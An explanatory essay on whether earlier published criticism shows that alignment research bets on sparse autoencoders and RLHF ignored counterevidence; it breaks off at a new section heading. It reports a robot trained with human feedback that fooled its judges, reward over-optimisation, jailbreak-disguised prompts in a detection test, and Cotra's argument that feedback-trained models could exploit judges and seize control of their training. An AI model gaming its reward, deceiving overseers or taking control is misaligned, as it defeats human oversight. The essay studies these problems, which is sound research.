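# Does published dissent at the time show that an alignment research bet ignored counterevidence?

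## What the excuse claims and what dissent could refute

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the goals and values people want them to have, and to give people ways to check whether they do. One survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), treats a better understanding of advanced systems as crucial to "their alignment with human values" and to avoiding catastrophe. Much of this work consists of research bets, which commit people, money and time to a method before anyone knows whether it works. Two prominent examples are sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features for people to interpret, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned predictor of human preferences.

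Alignment researchers can seldom wait for proof, because they want methods ready before the systems that will need them exist, and they often lack a right answer to check a method against. For example, nobody has a list of the concepts a language model actually uses, so an autoencoder's list can't be checked against it. Early failures are also hard to interpret. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that techniques that end up very good often start out much worse than their established rivals.

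When a bet disappoints, a backer may say that nobody could have known, and a critic may respond by citing an objection that was already in print. How much the objection proves depends on what the backer meant, what kind of objection it was, and when the backer made the bet.

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) includes most of such an exchange. In March 2025 Nanda's team moved away from fundamental research on the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in a forum post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to the model's activations, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers built on SAE features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar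 prompts, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team wrote that the result surprised them.

They did not claim that it was unforeseeable. If a backer were to claim that nobody could have seen this coming, a critic could cite *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a forum post published on 17 November 2023, sixteen months before the announcement. Its author, a participant in a training programme for alignment researchers, ran film reviews through two small language models and trained classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, some using the raw activations and others using the sparse features. The classifiers that used sparse features did "significantly worse".

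### Four claims in one sentence

"Nobody could have known" can carry any of these claims:

- Nobody knew of the fault.
- Somebody knew, but the information was out of the backers' reach.
- The information was in reach, but it was not credible.
- It was credible, but other considerations outweighed it.

Each claim requires a backer to concede something that the claim above it rules out. If one claim is refuted, the backer can fall back on the next and still word the excuse the same way.

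An earlier report of a fault refutes the claim that nobody knew of it, since whoever published the report had at least seen signs of the fault. This holds only if the old fault and the new one are the same. After the November 2023 post, it was false that nobody had seen sparse features lose to raw activations in a classification task. But the post did not cover harmful intent or disguised prompts, so a backer who defines the fault that narrowly can still say that nobody knew. People can also disagree about what the fault was. In the discussion of the DeepMind announcement, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might fail to beat an ordinary probe on such a test. He thought this showed the limits of interpretability in general more than those of SAEs. On his reading, the 2023 post was an early sign of a different problem from the one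 critics cite it for.

The critic needs other evidence to show that the information was within reach, because a public result can still sit in a neighbouring field's journals or in a place where the relevant people do not look. This post was on the forum where DeepMind's team later announced its retreat, so access was not an obstacle, but few people seem to have noticed it. It has 15 points from readers' votes in the list of links under *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a related post from the same training programme. The notice of Anthropic's main SAE paper, posted six weeks earlier, has 287 points on the forum's index page for the topic, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*.

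On the separate question of credibility, the backer has a fair case. The two models were tiny, at 70 million and 410 million parameters, and there was only one data set. The author asked in the post whether the result came from a mistake. A reader then checked the code and found that in an early layer only two features were active across the whole data set, so the classifier for that layer had almost no information to use. The author accepted the explanation. Someone who read the exchange in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that these autoencoders were poor and that better ones might do well.

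To refute the claim that other considerations outweighed the objection, a critic has to know what the backers stood to gain, how likely they thought that gain was, what resources the work required, and what else they could have done with those resources. A report of a fault contains almost none of this information.

### Two defences

The first three claims are versions of the ignorance defence, the argument that nobody could have known of the fault when the bet was made. A team cannot know of a fault that nobody has seen or that it has no way to read about. It also does not know of a fault if the only evidence gives no good reason to believe in it, though the team may have grounds to suspect it.

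The claim about outweighing belongs to the reasonableness defence, which holds that the bet was sound on the evidence then available, even if the fault was known. Nanda gives this kind of account himself. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to think SAEs could be a game changer and that they were "worth a lot of effort in case they would be". Someone can hold that view while expecting the method to fail, if success would be valuable enough. The effort was considerable. By Nanda's estimate, one release of open-source autoencoders took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing as training GPT-3, and Robert Wiblin called SAEs "the field's biggest bet" in a summary of his interview with Nanda. A negative result from 2023 still counts against this defence as a reason to lower the estimated chance of success, but it cannot settle whether the lowered chance was too low to justify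 the bet.

Unlike the ignorance defence, the reasonableness defence can hold even if everyone knew of the fault. But it also requires more than ignorance. A team may be unaware of a fault because it never ran an obvious and easy comparison, and then its ignorance does not show that the decision was sound. Smith and colleagues wrote that without a ground truth it was "pretty unclear how well they work", and Nanda now advises researchers to try the simplest alternatives before elaborate ones. Whether the team should have made that comparison earlier is a question about its conduct, and the answer does not depend on whether an outsider had already published one.

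The same people also cannot claim both that they did not know about a fault and that they knew about it and judged the risk worth taking. A backer who first claims ignorance, then says the risk was reasonable when the old post turns up, has changed the story. The new story may still be true, and the critic still has to answer it.

### Three kinds of counterevidence

Critics cite quite different things as dissent. One kind is an argued critique, which gives reasons to expect that a method will fail or that its reported successes mean less than they seem to. *EIS XIII*, a May 2024 forum post about Anthropic's SAE work, is a good example because its author had put probabilities on ten things the work might achieve, so the critique could turn out wrong in a way that a general complaint could not. By the author's count, the work achieved three. The author gave it 1 − *p* points for each achievement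 with predicted probability *p* and subtracted *p* points for each one missed, so the total is the number achieved minus the sum of the probabilities. The author reported a total of −0.74, which means that the predictions had added up to 3.74 achievements.

General complaints are more common and harder to date. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott listed older interpretability methods that had disappointed. One was meant to highlight the important parts of an image, but its output hardly changed when researchers scrambled layers of the model. The essay mentions that its author had been pointing out such limitations for years, and Hendrycks had also mentored the author of the November 2023 post. But the essay appeared two months after DeepMind's announcement, and its recollection of earlier warnings doesn't show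 exactly when they were made or how they were worded.

A replication fails when someone tries to reproduce a reported benefit and does not find it. Similarly, in machine learning, a benefit often disappears when someone makes the comparison harder. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising in the researchers' own work, but the improvement disappeared once they looked hard for a strong rival method. Evidence like this removes a reason to believe in the method, but it doesn't settle whether the method has some other use that nobody has tried.

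A known failure mode is a way the method goes wrong that someone, often one of its developers, has already observed and reported. Nanda's example is an autoencoder that should have one feature for "starts with E" and another for "elephant". Training rewards it for keeping few features active, so it learns to leave the first off whenever the second is on. The first feature then covers words that start with E, except "elephant" and some others. Researchers call this feature absorption. Nobody disputes that it happens, but backers and critics can disagree about whether it matters and whether it can be fixed. A later design did reduce it substantially. Smith and colleagues remarked that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental issues from fixable ones.

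The November 2023 post is best classed with the known failure modes. Its author had hoped that sparse features would make better classifiers, but nobody had reported that they did, so the post was not a failed replication.

### Three ways to ignore something

The accusation that a team "ignored" counterevidence is equally ambiguous. It may mean that nobody on the team read the objection, that somebody read it but gave no answer, or that the team answered it and carried on as before. The last may not be a failing, because the answer may have been right.

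In the public record, an objection that nobody read looks the same as one that somebody read and left unanswered. To tell them apart, a critic needs evidence beyond the two publications, such as a citation, a comment, an email or a recollection. The November 2023 post did get an answer, from the reader who examined the code. The reader concluded, in part, that an autoencoder has to be extremely faithful to the model before anyone can use it for so narrow a task. Researchers who agreed would have had a reason to build more faithful autoencoders, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish that from continuing regardless of the objection.

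It matters, too, whom the accusation is about. A field does not read a post; some of its members do.

### When the bet was made

"At the time" is meaningful only relative to a fixed adoption date, the date when a given team or field committed to the method. Published dissent counts as contemporaneous if it is a critique, failed replication or reported failure mode that was public by that date, or by the date of a later decision to expand the bet.

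The choice of adoption date can reverse the verdict. The forum's index lists an interim report on sparse autoencoders, a first attempt, from 13 December 2022. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) presented Anthropic's results on 4 October 2023. If that is the adoption date, the post of 17 November came too late for anyone to have ignored it. DeepMind's team published a new design that improved the method on 25 April 2024, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). If that is the adoption date, the post was already five months old.

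Even the April date favors the critic, because the team must have committed people to the paper some time before it was published. The publication date doesn't show whether the team did so before or after 17 November.

A bet therefore has several dates, and they deserve different standards. A first try takes few people and little money, and a team can sensibly make one despite serious doubts, since trying the method is how it would find out whether they are justified. An expansion commits more people and money, usually after some encouraging results, and the team then has more reason to consider a negative result already in print. Continuation is harder to date because teams often continue without deciding to and may leave no document that marks it, although every new paper or release is a point at which somebody could have stopped. An honest critic picks the decision before looking for dissent.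 Otherwise the critic will be drawn to the latest plausible date and the backer to the earliest.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Anyone who reviews this kind of record after the fact risks two errors of judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

Hindsight bias can make the ignorance defence look weaker than it is. A critic searching in 2025 already knows that SAEs lost to simple probes, and will notice a post with 15 points because it describes something similar. A reader in November 2023 had no such reason to pick it out from the other posts on the forum, many of which were enthusiastic.

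Outcome bias can distort how people assess the reasonableness defence, whether a bet succeeds or fails. If the autoencoders had beaten the probes, people would now be praising the decision to back them, though it would have rested on the same evidence. The outcome for SAEs is still in dispute. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered 9 per cent of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known beforehand. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs may be weak for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Someone who judged the bet by its outcome would condemn it after reading the first paper and pardon it after reading the second, even though the original decision was the same.

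## What was in print about sparse autoencoders, and when

Several complaints about sparse autoencoders follow from how researchers train them, so a dated record of the complaints has to start by describing the training.

### How the method works

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The list is hard to interpret because most positions in it, called neurons, don't stand for just one thing. In a small model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They proposed that this happens because of superposition, in which a model holds more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or mixture of neurons, and letting the directions overlap a little. This works only if few concepts are present at once.

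A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, described a simple version. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and produces a new vector c, usually a longer one:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

M is a matrix with one row for each candidate feature, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of c is the strength of one feature, and zero means that the feature is absent. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up the active features in proportion to their strengths:

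x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the i-th row of M, scaled to length one. Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths, and α sets its weight. The scaling matters because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the features longer and their strengths smaller.

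Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. After training, a person or another language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of it. The loss doesn't measure what features mean or what the model goes on to do with its activations, so researchers have to hope that a dictionary with a low loss is also the one the model uses.

Bricken and colleagues used separate weights for the encoder and the decoder. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model and focused on a dictionary that decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

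### What the features were for

Cunningham and colleagues ended their paper with the most ambitious use, called enumerative safety. If people had a complete and understandable list of a model's features, they might be able to guarantee that the model would not deceive them, though nearly the whole list would have to be right. Bricken and colleagues listed smaller uses, such as watching for one particular feature, which requires only that feature to be good, or changing the model's behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down.

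Backers of SAEs had different hopes for them. In the discussion under DeepMind's 2025 announcement, Nanda recalled early hopes of finding things nobody had thought to look for, representing them crisply and ideally decomposing the model completely. Marks replied that he had always treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations, though he accepted that many people, maybe most, had been excited about enumerative safety. A bad result could therefore remove one researcher's reason for working on SAEs without affecting another's.

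### Warnings from before autumn 2023

The experiment with scrambled layers that Hendrycks and Hiscott brought up in 2025 comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Some popular highlighting methods still produced much the same pictures, so people could learn little from those pictures about what the network had learned. Other methods passed the test because their pictures changed.

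In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model BERT. Researchers commonly interpreted a neuron by reading the sentences that activated it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that those sentences could share an obvious theme in one collection of texts and a quite different theme in another. They found the same for directions in the model's activation space, which makes the finding relevant to SAEs.

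Stephen Casper, then an MIT doctoral student who later wrote *EIS XIII*, began his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence on the same forum in February 2023. He complained that researchers judged interpretability tools by whether the explanations looked plausible, and he wanted them to show that the tools were useful in practice and competitive with other methods.

Anyone adopting a new interpretability method could learn from this work to check whether a randomised version does as well, whether a feature's description holds beyond its strongest examples, and whether the method beats the alternatives at a practical task. None of the work was evidence about SAEs, which few people had tried by then.

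### What the first papers admitted

Both autumn 2023 papers reported results beyond their strongest examples. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe a feature and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. In the model's early layers, SAE features scored far higher on average than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Scores also dropped considerably when the researchers tested descriptions only on randomly chosen passages, although SAEs stayed ahead of the other methods.

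Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script at all levels of activation. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens (words or fragments of words) on which the feature was active. The figure was 98 per cent where the feature was strongly active and 25 per cent where it was barely active. These results are a fairly good answer to the 2021 warning, at least for strong activations, but the researchers noted that they had picked this feature and a few others because they were easy to analyse.

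Cunningham and colleagues reported substantial faults in their own method. When they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The autoencoder was therefore losing information that the model needed. They also varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no setting that stood out. They took this as some evidence against a single correct way to break activations into sparse features, though they wanted many more experiments to confirm it. If there is no single correct list of features, enumerative safety has a serious problem that better training would not fix.

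Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working but found none satisfactory. They relied partly on inspecting features by eye, which was close to what Casper had criticized eight months earlier.

Anyone who adopted SAEs because of these papers could have read about the method's faults in the same papers. But both teams presented the faults as problems to solve, and Cunningham and colleagues proposed other autoencoder designs to reduce the loss of information. A reader could treat the perplexity figure as a reason to avoid SAEs or as a number to improve, and much of the follow-up work tried to improve it.

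Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with other ways of decomposing activations without labels, and the central claim of the Anthropic paper was that features were easier to interpret than neurons. Neither team's main argument depended on beating classifiers trained with labels, so the November 2023 forum post tested something neither team had promised. Researchers in the same training programme had also studied simple probes in 2023 and found that they made excellent classifiers. SAEs were only just becoming known, so the researchers did not test them. One of the researchers wrote under DeepMind's announcement that their results should probably have received more attention.

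### The expansion in 2024

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a progress update in early 2024. It referred to Anthropic's February notes as already out and to the team's own new SAE design, published on 25 April, as forthcoming. By then the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. This slightly narrows down when the team adopted SAEs, but not enough to show whether it was before or after the November post.

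The update contained negative results too. The team had tried to use SAE features to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The new vectors worked better than existing ones in some cases, but the team struggled in others. They described the encoder as a weak function with a range of issues, and warned that automated interpretability scores might introduce systematic biases. They were looking for faults in order to build better autoencoders.

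On 5 May Casper made ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which appeared on 21 May and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. He gave probabilities of 99, 95 and 80 per cent to three modest achievements, such as persuasive-looking examples and a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task. He gave between 5 and 25 per cent to each of seven more practical ones, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour. The paper achieved only the three modest ones, which added 0.26 points under his scoring rule, and the seven misses subtracted 1.00.

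Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. However, his own probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that all seven would fail, if they were independent, so even someone who shared his estimates shouldn't have been very surprised. The low probabilities are more informative than the score because they show that a critic had said publicly, before the paper came out, that it was unlikely to include practical uses. That doesn't mean he expected SAEs to fail at such uses if somebody tried.

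In September David Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption in *A Is for Absorption*, using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the right answers are known. Nanda's elephant example shows why training favours absorption. Suppose a model represents "elephant" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, e for "starts with E" and h for "elephant". An autoencoder with a feature for each has to switch both on at strength 1, and incurs a penalty of 2α. If it replaces h with a combined feature, (e + h)/√2, it can rebuild the same activation with that feature alone, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. With separate encoder weights, the autoencoder can learn to switch "starts with E" off for elephants and keep it on for eggs.

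Bricken and colleagues had reported a similar gap a year earlier. Their Arabic feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. They interpreted this as the two features splitting the cases between them, which may be right in that case. The 2024 paper made the pattern look like a fault, because a person who monitors one feature would miss every case where another fires instead. Chanin and colleagues also found that changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder was not enough to fix the problem.

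Results on practical tasks were mixed that year. Researchers at Anthropic, including Trenton Bricken, built classifiers to detect the misuse of biology and found a slight advantage for SAE features. Other researchers used features to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found that SAE features were worse than plain neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information. Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget knowledge relevant to bioweapons and found that manipulating SAE features worked less well than existing techniques.

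### The comparisons of early 2025

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reported a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 tasks, each a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. They trained the SAE classifiers on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples. The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a random yes example above a random no example, so guessing scores 0.5.

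The researchers tested what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of held-out examples and scored it on another set. They did this first without the SAE classifiers among the options and then with them. With plenty of clean data, they chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than without the SAE classifiers. An extra option can lower the score when it does well on the first set partly by luck.

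They had expected SAEs to struggle there, since an autoencoder discards some information and ordinary classifiers do well when data are plentiful. They therefore made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer up to nineteen times as common as the other, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAEs produced no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. Ordinary logistic regression also generally did better in eight further tests where the texts changed between training and testing, for example into another language. However, Smith and colleagues saw in these results a possible advantage for SAEs when the labels were very corrupt or data were very scarce.

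In one set of comparisons, the success of SAE classifiers depended heavily on the competing classifier. SAE classifiers won 2.2 per cent of comparisons when they used only the last token. They won 19.6 per cent when they could use each feature's highest value across the whole text, a result that could have been published as a success. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the competing classifier could also draw on the whole text.

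Kantamneni and colleagues also wrote that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They named only the geography and bioweapons papers, both from 2024, and not the November 2023 post. This counts against the charge that SAE researchers had ignored many failures, because few had been reported. Two of the co-authors, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, were on DeepMind's SAE team, so the remark is also some evidence of which negative results prominent backers knew about.

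The remark is also partly unfavorable to the backers. Kantamneni and colleagues explained that earlier work had mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. If few researchers run tests that could reveal failures, few failures will be published. Clear successes were also rare. The researchers listed three, each a detailed study of a single example, with competing methods of varying strength.

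### DeepMind's change of priorities

The test behind DeepMind's March 2025 announcement used 4,046 training prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The team disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to comply, such as asking it to play a role. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used tricks not in the training prompts. The linear probe scored 0.999 on these, on the same scale as above. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts well. Around 20 features together could fit them but did worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

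The team then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with those retrained on chat data. The autoencoders were discarding information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Cunningham and colleagues had reported in 2023 that their autoencoders lost information, but nobody could have predicted from a perplexity figure that the loss would affect this task in this way.

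The SAEs also helped the experiment by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this flaw and others before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understated the value of SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that people could find similar flaws without SAEs.

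Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. The autoencoders might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. They might also have represented misleading patterns as neatly as the real ones. The team guessed that several of these problems contributed, but said it was hard to draw a clear conclusion.

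The team also wrote that their own results alone would not have been enough to change course. They cited similar failures in probing, unlearning and steering, and the few convincing successes after so much work. They moved to other projects, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. The failures they cited dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the team responded within about a year of those results.

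### What the defenders answered

Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, defended the method by arguing that learning without labels is the only way to learn something new. A test that begins with a concept people already have, such as harmful intent, can't measure that advantage. Nanda agreed that finding unknown things remained promising, but said this was a weaker claim than the original hopes, and that his team had tested the stronger claims. He thought a crisp and complete decomposition should have done better.

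Marks disputed that last step. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He would have accepted a test in which a person reads the feature descriptions and decides which features the classifier may use. He also argued that poor reconstruction and blurry features count against SAEs in particular, while a win for a simple method without any interpretability counts against the whole field. This moves some of the blame from SAEs to interpretability in general, which other researchers in the field might not welcome.

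Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair from the start, because an SAE's features contain less information than the activations they come from, and the concept an SAE finds may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. The commenter argued that if the aim is to understand the model, the model's own version of the concept is the one worth having. A reader of Kantamneni and colleagues' forum summary objected that they had probed every task at the same layer, which could hurt SAEs more than the other methods. Someone replied, agreeing in principle but doubting that it would change much.

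Nanda replied to this kind of objection that people need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. Each side is consistent, because they are judging SAEs by different hopes among the original set. Experts who had seen all the results still disagreed about how much those results proved, and nobody had them in 2023.

### The random baselines of 2026

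Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so in February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the other designs recovered 3 of the 3,200.

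All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the more realistic data, so reconstruction error did not show which had found more of the true features. This supports the worry Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 about the lack of a good measure. It is weaker evidence that SAEs cannot work, because one design was much better than the rest at finding the features. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, and the researchers expect real ones to be harder.

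They then adapted the 2018 scrambling test to a real model. They trained autoencoders in which part of the dictionary was set at random and could change little or not at all during training, and compared them with ordinary ones. The best of these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for classification, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing specific facts in the model's output.

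In the version behind the closest results, the "random" features could still move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That leaves room for a good deal of learning, since a feature can turn about 37 degrees and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was originally perpendicular to it. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the features completely, explained variation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. Classification scores hardly fell, and in one setting the frozen version matched the trained one at 0.70. The classification benchmark therefore looks like the least trustworthy of the measures, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that fit almost any concept by chance.

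The researchers presented their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and said explicitly that they were not judging the method itself. None of their measures tests whether SAEs can help people discover concepts they weren't looking for, the use that Peng and colleagues defended.

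## What was in print about learning from human feedback, and when

Much of the early evidence against RLHF comes from the people who developed it. Researchers at OpenAI reported its best-known fault more than a year before the company used the method in a product. By contrast, the most damaging results on sparse autoencoders appeared after the field had expanded its work on them.

### How the method works

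RLHF is meant for tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write down a rule for producing one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The robot needed about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour.

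The choices train a separate network, the reward model, which gives every result a score r. The difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one result to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

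The system that learns the task is called the policy. For a chatbot, it is the language model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x as:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

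Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model has a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied. It also keeps them similar to the answers the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for very different answers may be worthless.

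### What the developers reported first

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017) described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people judging the clips, and their approval rewarded the trick. Someone had to notice the trick before the team could solve this particular problem, which they did by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

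The 2017 paper reports a failure that did not come from errors by the judges. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what mattered. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which made the rallies very long. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

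Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) tested how training harder against a reward model affected the quality of summaries. People judged summaries from a series of policies trained against an early version of the reward model, each with a different value of β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Light training improved the summaries, but stronger training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. In this problem, called over-optimisation, the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates,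 and more training produces more of them.

The paper compared this with optimising for ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a reference. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE. A critic who cited over-optimisation in 2020 as a reason not to use RLHF would therefore have had to name something better to optimise.

The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the largest reward model did so only 62.6 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also warned that malicious users could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive or to make people dependent on it. They did not present this as something that ordinary training might do by accident.

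### InstructGPT and Cotra's warnings

The clearest date for the adoption of RLHF in a product is 27 January 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's API, the service through which customers used its language models. OpenAI had by then been testing InstructGPT models with customers for more than a year, but earlier versions had learned only from example answers, so the length of the test doesn't show when the company committed to RLHF.

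In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each of many other prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The researchers wrote that they added the drift penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Several of them, including Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano, had also written the 2020 paper, so they must have known about the fault.

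They had good reasons to go ahead anyway. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3. The final stage of training the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

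Ouyang and colleagues also reported other faults. The models hedged too much, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and the researchers said they had aligned the model to a particular group's preferences, not to human values in general. They acknowledged that the work did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

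Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had written about those problems in September 2021. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, she imagined a child who inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants sincerely want to help, some will do whatever earns the child's approval, and some have their own plans. All of them can do well in the interview. Cotra called the approval-seekers "sycophants" and argued that training a model on how good its behaviour looks could produce a sycophant.

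In July 2022 Cotra applied the argument to human feedback in detail, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Human judges make systematic mistakes, and a sufficiently capable model could learn to predict them. It would then earn more reward by exploiting them than by being honest. She argued that such a model could end up with an incentive to seize control of its own training.

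Her essays explain why a fault like the grasping robot's might get worse as models become more capable. But they contain no measurements, and the 2022 essay is about systems far more capable than InstructGPT, built by developers who take only basic precautions. In March 2021 she had encouraged researchers to train large models on difficult tasks with human feedback, citing the summarisation work as an example, so she did not simply oppose the method.

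### Over-optimisation and the launch of ChatGPT

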